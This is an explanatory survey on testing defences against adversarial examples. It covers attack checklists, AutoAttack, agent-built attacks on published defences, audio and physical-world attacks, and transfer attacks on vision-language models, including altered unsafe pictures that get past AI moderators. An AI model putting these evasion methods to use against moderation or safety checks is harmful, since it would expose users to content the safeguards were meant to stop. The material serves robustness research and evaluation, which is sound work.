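After testing the ten detectors, Carlini and Wagner made five recommendations, and noted that most of the papers they had examined followed none of them:

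- Use a strong iterative attack, and not only the fast gradient sign method or JSMA.
- Show that an attacker who knows the defence also fails.
- Report a detector's false positive rate along with its detection rate.
- Test on more than MNIST. Defences tested only on MNIST typically turned out to be useless on CIFAR-10, weaker there, or impossible to combine with an accurate classifier.
- Release the source code.

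The 2019 guidelines keep most of this and add ways to check whether an attack failed because of a problem with the attack itself rather than because the defence is robust. The table shows where each step comes from.

| Step | Source |
|---|---|
| State what the attacker wants, knows and may change | 2019 |
| Run a strong iterative attack on the defended network | 2016, 2017, 2019 |
| Design an attack for the whole defence | 2017, 2019 |
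| Try transfer from an undefended network | 2016, 2019 |
| Try attacks that do not use gradients | 2019 |
| Check that more steps and larger distortion help the attack | 2019 |
| Report false positives and detections | 2017, 2019 |
| Use harder data than MNIST | 2017 |
| Release code | 2017, 2019 (with trained models) |

The guidelines also correct a misuse of the detector study. Carlini and Wagner included the zero-knowledge attacker, who does not know about the detector, only to show that some detectors failed even against this attacker. They later regretted not saying this explicitly, and asked researchers to stop citing the study as a reason to test against such an attacker.

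Carlini and colleagues warn against following their checklist mechanically. A worthless defence could satisfy every item, and Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, one of the strongest defences, did not satisfy them all.

### Stating the claim

A hypothetical detector for CIFAR-10, whose figures here and later are also invented, illustrates the steps. It rounds each pixel value to one of 32 levels and makes ten copies of the result, each rotated by a different random angle of up to 10 degrees. If the classifier gives all ten copies the same label, the detector accepts the image and returns that label. Otherwise it rejects the image. Its designers report that it rejects 1% of ordinary images and 96% of images made with the fast gradient sign method.

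Anyone who proposes a defence first needs a threat model, which specifies what the attacker knows, what the attacker may change and what counts as success. Without one, there is no way to tell whether a successful attack disproves the claim that the defence works, since an attacker with no limits can replace the whole picture. A suitable threat model would allow the attacker to know the classifier and the whole defence procedure, and to change each pixel value by at most 8/255. The attack would succeed if the detector accepts the changed image and the classifier gives it a wrong label.

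The attacker does not know which angles the detector will draw. Carlini and colleagues accept a secret of this kind if the defender can easily replace it and nobody can extract it by querying the system. Drawing new angles for each image meets both conditions. Using one secret angle for every image probably would not, because an attacker could compare the system's answers with those for copies rotated by known angles.

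A threat model should not restrict how the attacker searches. Few realistic attackers could afford 100 steps of gradient descent but not 1,000.

Adversarial tests are also useful where nobody is attacking. If a system fails once in a billion random cases, a million random trials have only a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. A deliberate search is much more likely to find one.

### Attacking the whole defence

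The inventors tested their detector with one weak attack on the bare classifier. A proper test attacks the rounding, the rotations and the classifier together. Write *q* for the rounding, *r*ⱼ for a random rotation and ℓ for the logit loss with target *t*. The attacker looks for a change δ that solves

$$\text{minimise } \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \ell\bigl(r_j(q(x+\delta))\bigr) \quad \text{such that } \|\delta\|_\infty \le 8/255.$$

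The attacker uses EOT to handle the random angles and BPDA to handle the rounding, treating the rounding as the identity function when computing gradients. The attacker needs no separate loss term for the detector, because it accepts any image whose rotated copies all get the target label.

If this attack fails, the tester should switch off parts of the defence to find out why. With the ten angles fixed, the detector is no longer random, and the attack should succeed much more often. If it still fails, the tester can remove the rotations and attack the classifier with rounding alone. If that fails too, the stand-in for rounding is probably the problem. Once the attack works on the simplified system, the tester restores the parts one at a time and checks that the attack's success rate falls as expected.

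Carlini and colleagues recommend testing a newly written attack on defences that other researchers have already broken, or on deliberately weak models.

### Signs of a failed attack

Suppose the tester's first attack takes 50 steps and uses a single random rotation at each step. It gets 41% of images past the detector at the permitted distortion. Doubling the number of steps raises this to 55%, so 50 steps were too few. The tester then averages over 30 rotations and increases the number of steps until doubling it no longer changes the success rate, which happens at 1,000 steps.

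The tester also repeats both attacks with other limits on the change to each pixel value:

| Largest permitted change | First attack | Improved attack |
|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 35% | 58% |
| 8/255 | 41% | 83% |
| 16/255 | 38% | 97% |
| No limit | 64% | 100% |

A reader could spot two faults in the first attack without running any code. Its success rate falls from 41% to 38% when the limit doubles, which should never happen. It also fails on 36% of images when there is no limit.

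Carlini and colleagues point out that an attacker who can change each pixel by up to 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, can turn any image plain grey, so an ordinary classifier's accuracy cannot exceed random guessing. This check does not carry over directly to a detector, which could reject grey images. But with no limit on the change, the attacker can substitute an ordinary photograph of another class that the detector accepts, so the attack should succeed 100% of the time.

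For an attack with no limit, the figure to report is the average or median distortion it needed.

### Other routes to the same image

Next the tester makes high-confidence adversarial examples on the undefended classifier and tries them on the detector. Suppose 52% get through. The first attack had full access to the defence but reached only 41%, so it must have missed adversarial examples. The improved attack's 83% is higher than 52%, as it should be. Carlini and colleagues suggest choosing a source model as similar as possible to the defended one, and also trying an adversarially trained model or several models at once.

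Attacks that work without access to the classifier's gradients provide another check. Some estimate the gradient from small changes in the classifier's probabilities, and the Boundary Attack needs only the label. These attacks should do worse than a gradient attack on almost every image, so if they succeed where the gradient attack fails, the defence is probably masking its gradients. But those available in 2019 did badly against randomised models, so their failure against the rotation detector would be weak evidence of robustness unless the tester first fixed the angles.

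Even random guessing can expose a faulty attack. The tester tries a few hundred thousand random changes within the limit on each of about a hundred images. If any change fools the defence on an image where the gradient attack failed, the gradient attack needs to be improved.

The results of all these attacks belong together, image by image. Suppose attack A fools the defence on images 1 and 2 out of four, and attack B on image 3. The better attack leaves an accuracy of 50%, but an attacker who can use either leaves only 25%. If *f*(*a*(*x*)) is 1 when the defence withstands attack *a* on image *x* and 0 otherwise, the figure to report is

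$$\text{mean}_{x}\ \min_{a}\ f(a(x)), \qquad \text{not} \qquad \min_{a}\ \text{mean}_{x}\ f(a(x)).$$

Where a mathematical proof of robustness is available, Carlini and colleagues prefer it to any of these tests. Such a proof usually covers only the particular images tested, so it does not guarantee the same robustness on new ones. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* adds that randomised smoothing typically guarantees robustness only within distances smaller than changes people cannot see.

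The last step is to release the code, the trained model and a simple command that runs the complete defence on an image. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner spent five times as long rebuilding the defences of 2018 as attacking them. Published code is often not enough. When Carlini and colleagues collected defences for their 2025 benchmark, *AutoAdvExBench*, they found 211 suitable papers with public code but could reproduce only 46. Most failures came from outdated libraries or missing instructions.

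### Why accuracy misleads

A single accuracy figure for a detector combines two different errors, missing adversarial images and flagging ordinary ones. Carlini and Wagner give the example of a detector with 60% accuracy. If half of the test images are adversarial, a detector can reach 60% by catching a fifth of the adversarial images and never flagging an ordinary one, which could be very useful. Another can reach 60% by catching every adversarial image but flagging 80% of the ordinary ones, which makes it worthless.

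Adversarial inputs are probably much rarer in use than in a test, which makes false positives more important. Suppose a service runs Carlini and Wagner's version of Metzen's detector, which has an 81% detection rate and a 28% false positive rate, on 1,000 adversarial images and 999,000 ordinary ones.

| Detection rate | False positive rate | Adversarial images caught | Ordinary images flagged | Share of flagged images that are adversarial |
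|---|---|---|---|---|
| 81% | 28% | 810 | 279,720 | 0.3% |
| 81% | 1% | 810 | 9,990 | 7.5% |
| 81% | 0.08% | 810 | 799 | 50% |

At a false positive rate of 28%, someone would have to check about 346 flagged images to find one adversarial example. The detector would classify about 72% of all images correctly, whereas a detector that never flagged anything would classify about 99.9% correctly.

Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting at least the detection rate at 1% false positives. The second row of the table is optimistic about the detector, because one that flags fewer ordinary images normally catches fewer adversarial ones. Even with its figures, more than nine out of ten alarms would be false. A full curve of detection rates against false positive rates lets readers choose the point that suits their use.

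The 190 images that get through also matter, since an attacker may be able to try again. If each attempt had an independent 19% chance of evading the detector, an attacker would have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. This assumes the attacker knows nothing about the detector.

### Where the Carlini–Wagner attack stands now

In 2019, Carlini and colleagues still recommended starting with the L2 attack for L2 distortion and projected gradient descent for L∞ distortion. They added that no attack is strongest against every model.

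Most robustness tests now use AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published in 2020. It answers a different question from the Carlini–Wagner attack. The tester fixes a limit, and AutoAttack checks whether it can find an adversarial example within it, instead of looking for the closest one. It runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as robust only if all four fail:

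- projected gradient descent with cross-entropy, which adjusts its own step size;
- the same method with a loss based on a ratio of logits;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the label;
- Square Attack, which changes randomly chosen squares of the image and does not use gradients.

The ratio loss develops Carlini and Wagner's idea of comparing logits. In its untargeted form, with *y* as the correct class, the attacker tries to push the following quantity below zero:

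$$\frac{Z_y - \max_{i \neq y} Z_i}{Z_{(1)} - Z_{(3)}}.$$

*Z*₍₁₎ and *Z*₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest logits. If a classifier gives a picture of a cat logits of 2 for "cat", 1 for "dog" and 0 for "ship", the ratio is (2 − 1)/(2 − 0) = 0.5. Multiplying all the logits by 100, roughly as defensive distillation did, leaves the ratio at 0.5.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models. All but one were less accurate under the attack than the original paper had reported, often by more than ten percentage points.

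Newer attacks also search for the closest adversarial example with much less computation. Jérôme Rony and colleagues' DDN attack (2018) sets the L2 length of the change at each step and uses the gradient only to choose its direction. After each step, it shortens the length if the image is adversarial and increases it if not, so it does not need the constant *c* or the repeated searches for it.

In the earlier two-pixel example, the closest adversarial example was 0.141 away. If the perturbation's length starts at 1 and changes by 5% per step, DDN reaches 0.142 in about 40 steps, while the Carlini–Wagner program may take up to 90,000. Rony and colleagues reported that, on real images, DDN achieved distortions comparable to those of the Carlini–Wagner attack in as few as 100 steps.

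AttackBench, a comparison by Antonio Cinà and colleagues (2024), gives every attack the same budget of passes through the network. For each image it records the smallest distortion found by any attack, and it scores each attack by how close it comes to that minimum. It covers more than 100 implementations in over 800 configurations, and only a few outperformed the rest. The fixed budget puts the original Carlini–Wagner attack at a disadvantage because it searches repeatedly. Cinà and colleagues also found programming faults that stopped many attacks from finding better solutions or from running at all, so a result may depend on the implementation as well as the attack.

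The Carlini–Wagner attack is no longer the obvious first choice for a new evaluation, though its logit loss remains widely used. A tester with enough time can still run the attack as an independent check, especially on L2 distortion.

### The best robust accuracy so far

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks defended classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack, or under a stronger attack if one is known. It restricts which models can enter, to keep out defences that only make gradients useless. In April 2026, the highest accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 was 73.71%, when the attack could change each pixel value by up to 8/255. The same network had 93.68% accuracy on unaltered images. An undefended network on the list had 94.78% accuracy without an attack and 0% with one.

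These entries show how the best results improved:

| Year | Training | Accuracy on ordinary images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | With additional unlabelled images | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | Larger network, additional images | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2023 | With 50 million synthetic images | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | With 300 million synthetic images | 93.68% | 73.71% |

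All five use adversarial training, so most of the progress has come from using more data and larger networks with the same basic method. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 real training images, and the synthetic ones came from generative models. The best entry without additional or synthetic images reached 58.09%, though it also used a smaller network. On CIFAR-100, the best robust accuracy listed on RobustBench is only 42.66%.

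Brian Bartoldson and colleagues, who trained the leading CIFAR-10 network, studied how robustness grows with the size of the network and the amount of data. They predicted that robustness would level off near 90%. From a small test with people, they estimated that human accuracy on attacked images would also level off near 90%, because some attacks changed what the image showed.

The leaderboard also shows why AutoAttack alone is not enough. Adding a method called MeanSparse to the leading network appeared to raise the network's robust accuracy to 75.28%. An attack that used a stand-in gradient for the added step reduced this to 73.10%, slightly below the network's accuracy without MeanSparse. Another entry added a component based on differential equations to an adversarially trained network and had 71.28% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Adversarial examples transferred from the network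 without this component helped to reduce that to 64.20%. In both cases, one of the additional tests from the 2019 guidelines revealed the overestimate.

### Testing the test

The checks described so far require someone to notice a suspicious result. Maura Pintor and colleagues, including Carlini, turned several of them into automatic measurements, called indicators of attack failure (2022). The indicators look for six problems:

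- The gradient is missing or zero.
- The model's predictions change when the tester repeats them.
- The search passed through an adversarial example but returned a different image at the end.
- The loss was still falling when the search stopped.
- The attack succeeds on an undefended model, but its images do not transfer to the defence.
- The attack fails even with no limit on distortion.

Each indicator suggests a repair. For instance, if the search passed through an adversarial example, the program should keep the best image from any step. But an attack that shows none of the six indicators can still be weak. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) calls these indicators passive and proposes an active test that plants adversarial examples for the attack to find.

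This binarisation test changes the defended network into one with two classes:

1. Take an image and draw many random points close to it, well within the permitted distance. Label them "original".
2. Draw one or more points at the edge of the permitted distance. Label them "changed".
3. Keep the defended network's layers except the last, and train a new final layer to separate the two groups.
4. Run the attack on the new network, starting from the image.

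The new network gives the original image the label "original" and at least one permitted image the label "changed", so an adversarial example exists. If the attack often fails to find one, it is too weak to support a claim about the defence. The tester also tries random guesses. If the guesses succeed about as often as the attack, the planted examples are too easy to find and the test needs to be harder.

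The original evaluations of 11 of 13 published defences failed this test, and stronger attacks that had broken those defences passed it. A good attack must pass, but passing does not prove that it will succeed on the unmodified defence. Replacing the last layer could hide a fault there, such as the enormous logits that distillation produces.

### Can AI agents evaluate defences?

Tramèr and colleagues argued in 2020 that people have to design adaptive attacks by hand, and their own method required judgement at every step. They looked for possible weak points in each defence's paper and code, wrote a loss function suited to gradient descent, chose how to minimise it, and revised their ideas after each attempt.

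Carlini and colleagues used *AutoAdvExBench* to measure how well language models can break defences. It contains 51 implementations of defences from research papers and 24 simpler ones from a self-study course. An agent gets a defence's code and 1,000 images, and must alter the images within a fixed limit. The agent breaks the defence if accuracy on the altered images is less than half of what it was on the originals.

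Existing general-purpose coding agents broke none of the 51 research defences. Carlini and colleagues therefore built an agent that works through four steps. These are the results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the first version of the study:

| Step | Research defences completed |
|---|---|
| Run the defence on an image | 31 of 51 |
| Make it differentiable | 22 |
| Make a useful fast gradient sign attack | 13 |
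| Extend it to a successful iterative attack | 11 |

Of the 40 failures, 29 happened before the agent had a gradient to follow. In one later failure, the model replaced a step that had no gradient with an invented gradient, the sum of the input pixels, which did not point towards an adversarial example. When a defence's obfuscated gradients made the iterative attack fail, the model never found the right fix. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, mostly because the models kept calling functions that version lacked.

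Carlini and colleagues reported higher success rates in the version they published in July 2025. Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the research defences, and a combination of agents broke 37% of them and 87% of the course exercises. Newer models probably do better.

The results show that people no longer have to design every adaptive attack by hand, but the results do not refute Tramèr and colleagues' argument that any given attack can fail against a weak defence. An agent avoids part of this problem because it writes a new attack for each defence. Some of its successes may still depend partly on published attacks in its training data, although giving the models the relevant attack paper did not significantly improve their results.

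A perfect score may also be impossible, because the leading network on RobustBench would count as broken only if its accuracy fell below about 47%, and the strongest known attack leaves it at almost 74%. An agent's failure can therefore be due to real robustness, obfuscated gradients or an old software library, and a tester has to look at the step where the agent stopped to tell which.

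## How far do the results reach beyond small changes to images?

Most of the attacks so far assume an attacker who starts from a given image, may change it only slightly and often knows the whole model. Critics argue that few real attackers work under these conditions. Their objections concern how useful a defence is in practice, and experiments on speech, physical objects and newer kinds of model resolve some of them.

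### Attackers with easier options

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, looked for a real system that someone would have reason to attack only with changes nobody could see. They found no compelling example. They distinguished five kinds of attacker by what each may submit:

- An altered input that people cannot tell from the original.
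- An altered input that keeps its content. Someone who streams a boxing match illegally must keep it watchable, but viewers will put up with a cropped picture.
- Any input that does not arouse suspicion, such as a disguise that gets past both a face-recognition camera and a guard.
- Any input that does a certain job. Spam must still advertise something, and malware must still run.
- Any input at all, as when a thief tries to unlock a stolen phone.

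Research on defences had mostly assumed the first kind. The usual example was a subtly altered stop sign that a self-driving car misreads. But someone who wants to cause a crash can knock the sign over or put a bag over it, which takes no knowledge of machine learning. The car's designers have to prepare for missing signs anyway.

Gilmer and colleagues also described an attacker who submits ordinary, unmodified images until the classifier gets one wrong. Many defences made this attack easier because they lowered accuracy on ordinary images. This part of the objection has since weakened, because the leading network on RobustBench is almost as accurate on ordinary images as the undefended network listed there.

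Goodfellow, a co-author, disagreed about how much such errors matter. An attacker cares whether an error is easy to find, repeatable and common to many models, and gradient attacks produce errors of this kind. Carlini and colleagues gave a reason to study small changes that is unrelated to security. Even where a model is more accurate than people, an attacker can often reduce it to random guessing with changes that would not fool a person, although people who see an image only briefly can be fooled too. This gap suggests that models and people make decisions differently.

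The objection weakens claims of security more than it weakens Carlini and Wagner's negative results. If a defence fails against an attacker who may make only invisible changes, it also fails against one with more freedom, who can submit the same images. But a defence that withstands all small changes may still fail when an attacker puts a bag over a stop sign.

### What real attackers do

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved adversarial examples or gradients. They also obtained data from a security company whose neural network detects phishing websites. In July 2022, the network gave uncertain results for about 9,000 phishing pages. Most were unlike anything in its training data. In others, the attackers had used old tricks, which *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024)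 lists as blurring, cropping and misspelling.

Other reviews reach similar conclusions. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) finds that many supposed real-world attacks were either staged by academics or offered no benefit to any plausible attacker. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies the argument to network intrusion detection systems, where outsiders cannot see the model's gradients or query it freely.

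This evidence could miss some attacks. The phishing sample contained only pages that made the detector uncertain, so it would leave out a high-confidence adversarial example, which would make the detector confidently wrong. An incident database lists only attacks that somebody noticed. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge the limit. On whether real attackers compute gradients, they write, "We cannot prove it (yet)".

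Their stronger point is that a real attacker picks the method that works with the least effort. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The winners were also the last to submit and the third-placed team the first, so the number of queries is a poor measure of total effort. Real attackers also often have to get past more than one model. Facebook's spam detection, for example, has several layers that mix machine learning with other techniques. The first layers block attacks that need many attempts, and attackers see the result only after a delay, which makes it harder to learn from.

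### Distance and human sight

The L0, L2 and L∞ distances compare images pixel by pixel, but people don't see images that way. Suppose an image shows a white vertical line, 20 pixels high, on a black background. Moving the line one pixel to the right turns 20 pixels white and 20 black, so the L2 distance between the two images is √40, or about 6.3. Hardly anyone would notice the move, yet this distance is several times as large as that of the changes that fool an undefended MNIST network.

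L2 distance can place a noisy copy of a digit further from the original than a different digit. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, shows a 7 and a 9 from MNIST with an L2 distance of only 3.21. Adding or subtracting 0.3 at every pixel gives a distance of 8.4 and leaves most digits readable. L∞ does better here because it measures the largest difference at any pixel, which is 0.996 between the 7 and the 9 but only 0.3 for the noisy copy.

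A defence that fails against small changes is still inadequate. People cannot see a small enough change, whichever of the distances the attacker used, so a classifier that changes its label in response has made a mistake. Robustness to such changes is necessary for security against these attacks, but not sufficient.

Gilmer and colleagues demonstrated the second half of this on Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, which nobody had broken for L∞ changes of up to 0.3. They altered only the background, with no limit on the size of the change, and the network's accuracy fell to 0%. In another test, they drew a line across the image at a random angle and needed a median of six attempts to find one that caused an error. This attack used no gradients or other information about the network.

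### Attackers who know less

Carlini and Wagner usually gave the attacker complete knowledge of the model, which few outsiders have. Their own limited-knowledge tests are the most direct evidence that an attack can succeed without it. Images made to fool an attacker's own copies of Grosse's detector and MagNet nearly always got past the originals.

The assumption also follows a principle from 1883, when the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher must remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Users can replace a leaked key, but not a whole system. A network's weights make a poor key because another network trained on similar data tends to have similar weaknesses. The weights can also leak. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* describes how information exposed at the face-recognition company Clearview AI could have let an attacker obtain details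 of its models.

Secrecy still makes attacks harder. Published attacks that only query a model report success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries, but *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* finds them less effective on real cloud services and attributes the difference to common mistakes in the experiments. An operator can also record each user's queries and reject those that resemble earlier ones, since such attacks submit many slightly different versions of one image. This defense did well in early tests, but *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks* (2023) later found it still vulnerable.

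So secrecy is useful as an additional obstacle, but a defender who relies on it cannot know how long it will last.

### When a weak detector is still useful

Carlini and Wagner asked whether a detector can withstand an attacker who adapts to it. Gilmer and colleagues point out that attackers may instead settle on a method before the defender responds. The defender can then collect their images and train a detector on them. Grosse's and Gong's detectors did well under these conditions on MNIST, but Metzen's flagged too many ordinary CIFAR-10 images to be practical, even against an attacker who never adapted.

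A limit on attempts helps too. Suppose a social network bans an account as soon as its detector flags an image, and the detector misses 19% of adversarial images. An attacker then needs about five accounts, on average, for each image that gets through. If accounts are expensive, the attacker may go elsewhere. Apruzzese and colleagues likewise see value in defences that stop only attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common.

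The protection disappears if attackers can practise in private, because someone with a similar detector can discard every image it flags and submit only the rest. Attackers can also sometimes evade a detector without knowing about it, as Sharma and Chen showed by raising the confidence margin to evade feature squeezing. A detector of this kind is worth using only while attackers are careless or have few tries, and its owner has to keep checking whether that is still true.

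### Attacking speech recognition

In *Audio Adversarial Examples* (2018), Carlini and Wagner applied their method to Mozilla's version of DeepSpeech, a neural network that turns speech into text. An earlier attack on speech recognition could only produce transcriptions that sounded like the original phrase, and its inventors had suggested that targeted attacks were much harder for speech than for images.

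A speech recogniser outputs text rather than choosing from a fixed list of classes. DeepSpeech divides a recording into 50 frames per second and gives each frame a probability for every letter, a space and a "blank". A decoder then merges adjacent repeated symbols and drops the blanks, so *a*, *a*, *b*, blank, blank, *b* becomes "abb". Many sequences of symbols give the same text, so the probability of a phrase is the sum of the probabilities of all the sequences that produce it. Such networks are usually trained to minimise the negative logarithm of this probability, called the CTC loss.

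Carlini and Wagner measured the change δ by its loudest point relative to that of the recording *x*, in decibels:

$$\text{dB}_x(\delta) = 20 \log_{10} \frac{\max_i |\delta_i|}{\max_i |x_i|}.$$

With *t* as the target phrase and ℓ as the CTC loss, the attack solves

$$\text{minimise } \|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot \ell(x+\delta,\, t) \quad \text{such that } \text{dB}_x(\delta) \le \tau.$$

Whenever the attack succeeds, the attacker lowers τ and continues from the solution just found, much as in the L∞ attack on images. The attacker computes the gradient through the whole system, including the step that converts sound into frequencies.

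Carlini and Wagner took 100 recordings and tried to get each one transcribed as ten random wrong phrases. The attack succeeded every time, with every letter of the transcription matching the chosen phrase. The change to the recording averaged −31 dB relative to the original, which means its peak was about 1/35 of the recording's peak. They compare this to the difference between the background noise of a quiet room and a person talking. The level varied widely, though, and at the upper end of the range, −15 dB, the change's peak was more than a sixth of the recording's.

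Minimising the CTC loss keeps strengthening letters that are already right, which is unnecessary. Carlini and Wagner therefore used the result of the first attack to fix which letter belongs in which frame. They applied a loss that becomes zero for each frame once the correct letter scores highest, and gave every frame its own constant *c*, since some letters are harder to produce than others. (The printed formula has its sign reversed, so it would penalise frames where the correct letter leads.) These changes reduced the average distortion to −38 dB, or about 1/79 of the peak. The resulting recordings reliably fool only a simple decoder that takes the likeliest symbol in each frame. A decoder that compares several candidate sentences often produces something close to the target but not identical.

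The attack also made DeepSpeech transcribe classical music as speech, at −20 dB, and it made DeepSpeech transcribe speech as silence, at less than −45 dB. Silencing speech is easiest because the attacker does not have to create any letters.

Adding faint random noise to an altered recording removed the wrong transcription, and so did playing it through a loudspeaker. Making the change withstand noise required about 10 dB more distortion, which roughly triples its size, and making it withstand MP3 compression required about 15 dB more. Carlini and Wagner expected later attacks to work through the air, but called their own a limited threat because it did not. The experiment shows that the method is not confined to images or to a small set of labels. Carlini and Wagner tested only one recogniser, with full knowledge of its parameters, and did not establish whether such recordings also fool other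 recognisers.

### Printing, filming and turning objects

A camera never captures the exact pixels that an attacker chose. Printing shifts the colours, and the angle, the lighting and the camera's noise alter the picture further. Kurakin and colleagues photographed their printed images without carefully controlling the light or distance, and they had not tried to prepare the images for printing and photographing.

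They measured the damage by a "destruction rate", the share of successful adversarial images that the classifier labels correctly after the change. If 80 images fool the classifier on screen and it labels 20 of them correctly from the photos, the rate is 25%. According to the survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, images from the fast gradient sign method survived especially well. Iterative attacks find finer patterns, which are more effective on screen but more easily damaged by printing.

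An attacker can prepare for these distortions. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced expectation over transformation for this purpose, and researchers later used it to attack randomised defences. They computed the colours of a plastic turtle so that an ImageNet classifier would label it a rifle. At each step they rendered the turtle from random angles and distances, under varying light and with simulated printing errors, and averaged the gradients. Then they 3D-printed the turtle and took 100 photos. The classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 of them, some other wrong object in 16 and a turtle in two. For a baseball designed to be labelled an espresso, the attack succeeded in 59.

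An attack needs larger changes to work from more viewpoints. The simulated 3D objects needed about 100 times as much change, by a measure of colour difference per pixel, as flat images that had to withstand only rotation, scaling, shifts, noise and changes in brightness. An attack that works in the physical world may therefore be visible.

Small changes to an image can sometimes still fool a classifier after the image is printed flat and photographed. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) identifies printing as the main obstacle. Its attack takes the classifier's prediction from a photo of the print, but computes the gradient as if printing and photographing left the image unchanged, the same trick that defeats rounding. With pixel changes capped at values from 2/255 to 16/255, the attack cut accuracy to zero in many cases. The experiment used only six images,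 and the attacker had to photograph the prints during the attack.

Results on real cars are mixed. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that printed speed-limit signs consistently fooled a commercial system on the road. A larger study, *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), found that published attacks worked every time against certain functions of certain commercial systems, but overall worked much less often than expected. A likely reason is that many of these systems store a sign's location after recognising it once, so an attacker who wants to hide the sign has to succeed in nearly every frame.

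### Models that read images and text

Many chatbots now accept pictures, and an attacker can try to make them describe something that is not there. The companies that run the leading models keep the weights secret, so attacks on those models rely on transfer.

The usual substitute is CLIP, an openly available network that represents pictures and captions as lists of numbers, with matching pairs close together. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) alter a picture until three versions of CLIP represent it much as they represent a different, chosen picture and its caption. They compare the representations in several late layers instead of only the last, randomly switch off parts of the networks and penalise disagreement between them. Carlini and Wagner used similar reasoning in their attacks on dropout and MagNet, where an image that fooled enough variants usually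 fooled a new one.

With changes of up to 16/255, ten commercial models described the chosen picture 77.1% of the time on average. The figure was 77.2% for GPT-5.4, 81.6% for Claude 4.6 and 80.9% for Gemini 3.1. On six of the ten models, they also tried smaller limits:

| Largest change per pixel value | Best earlier attack | Nie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 34.3% | 47.7% |
| 12/255 | 60.2% | 67.3% |
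| 16/255 | 69.7% | 81.4% |

A language model judged success by comparing the victim model's descriptions of the altered picture and the chosen picture, so the exact percentages depend on that judge and its threshold. A separate test avoided this problem by having the six models answer questions about pictures, and their accuracy fell from 60.7% to 16.1%. Longer reasoning did not reliably protect the models. On GPT-5.5, the attack's success rate rose from 64% without reasoning to 70% with a lot of it.

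In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) cover parts of a picture, observe how a model's description changes, and put more of the distortion where the model seems easiest to mislead. They report success rates of up to 97% on GPT-5, Gemini-3.5-Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 when they could query the target model first, and up to 93% when they used an open model for this step instead.

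These results weaken two of the earlier objections. The attacker computes gradients only on public models and needs no access to the target. The attacker also has a plausible motive. Nie and colleagues altered violent, sexual and other unsafe pictures so that a model acting as a moderator would pass them. GPT-5.5's detection rate fell from 76.3% to 9.1%, and Claude Opus 4.8's from 65.7% to 1.0%. Someone who posts such a picture wants people to see it as it is, which fits the second kind of attacker on Gilmer and colleagues' list. Invisible changes help that attacker but aren't essential.

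Attacks transfer between models more easily for some goals than for others. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports that, across more than 40 models, images designed to override one model's safeguards rarely worked on another.

### The comparison with language models

In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), including Carlini and Tramèr, argue that attacks on language models are a harder problem to define, solve and evaluate than small changes to images, which are themselves still a largely unsolved problem.

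An attack on an image classifier succeeds if the label is wrong and the change to the image is within a set limit. The limit makes sense because the correct label depends on the picture, so replacing a cat with a dog changes the correct label and isn't an attack. For a language model, success may mean a "harmful" answer, which has no formal definition. There is also no natural limit on the input, because a model should refuse to help build a bomb however someone phrases the request.

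Searching for attacks is also harder with text, because it consists of separate symbols that an attacker cannot adjust by tiny amounts along a gradient. When Rando and colleagues wrote, people still found stronger attacks than automatic methods did. Defenders therefore lack the test that exposed weak image defences, a search that reliably finds attacks close to the worst case. But Rando and colleagues note that tailored attacks have broken published defences for language models too.

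Evaluators often use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. These judges make mistakes, and a defence that filters answers with a similar model may score almost perfectly because both models miss the same harmful answers. Companies also update their models without notice, so a later tester may not be able to repeat a result. Complex and secret safeguards protect users, but they make independent testing harder, which brings back the problem that Kerckhoffs described.

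Rando and colleagues also discuss opposing views. Researchers may have taken on harder problems because these are the ones that arise in practice, which Gilmer and colleagues had urged them to study. Newer models seem harder to attack, though they may have improved more in typical cases than in the worst case. Preventing harmful answers could even be the simpler task, since a model must only avoid certain outputs, whereas an image classifier must use every label and match each to the right images. But an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions, so it is hard to specify which outputs the model must avoid.

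They recommend that researchers either demonstrate a clear and immediate harm or study a narrow problem with exact rules, as the work on small image changes did. In their view, researchers who cannot solve narrow problems have little hope of solving broad ones.
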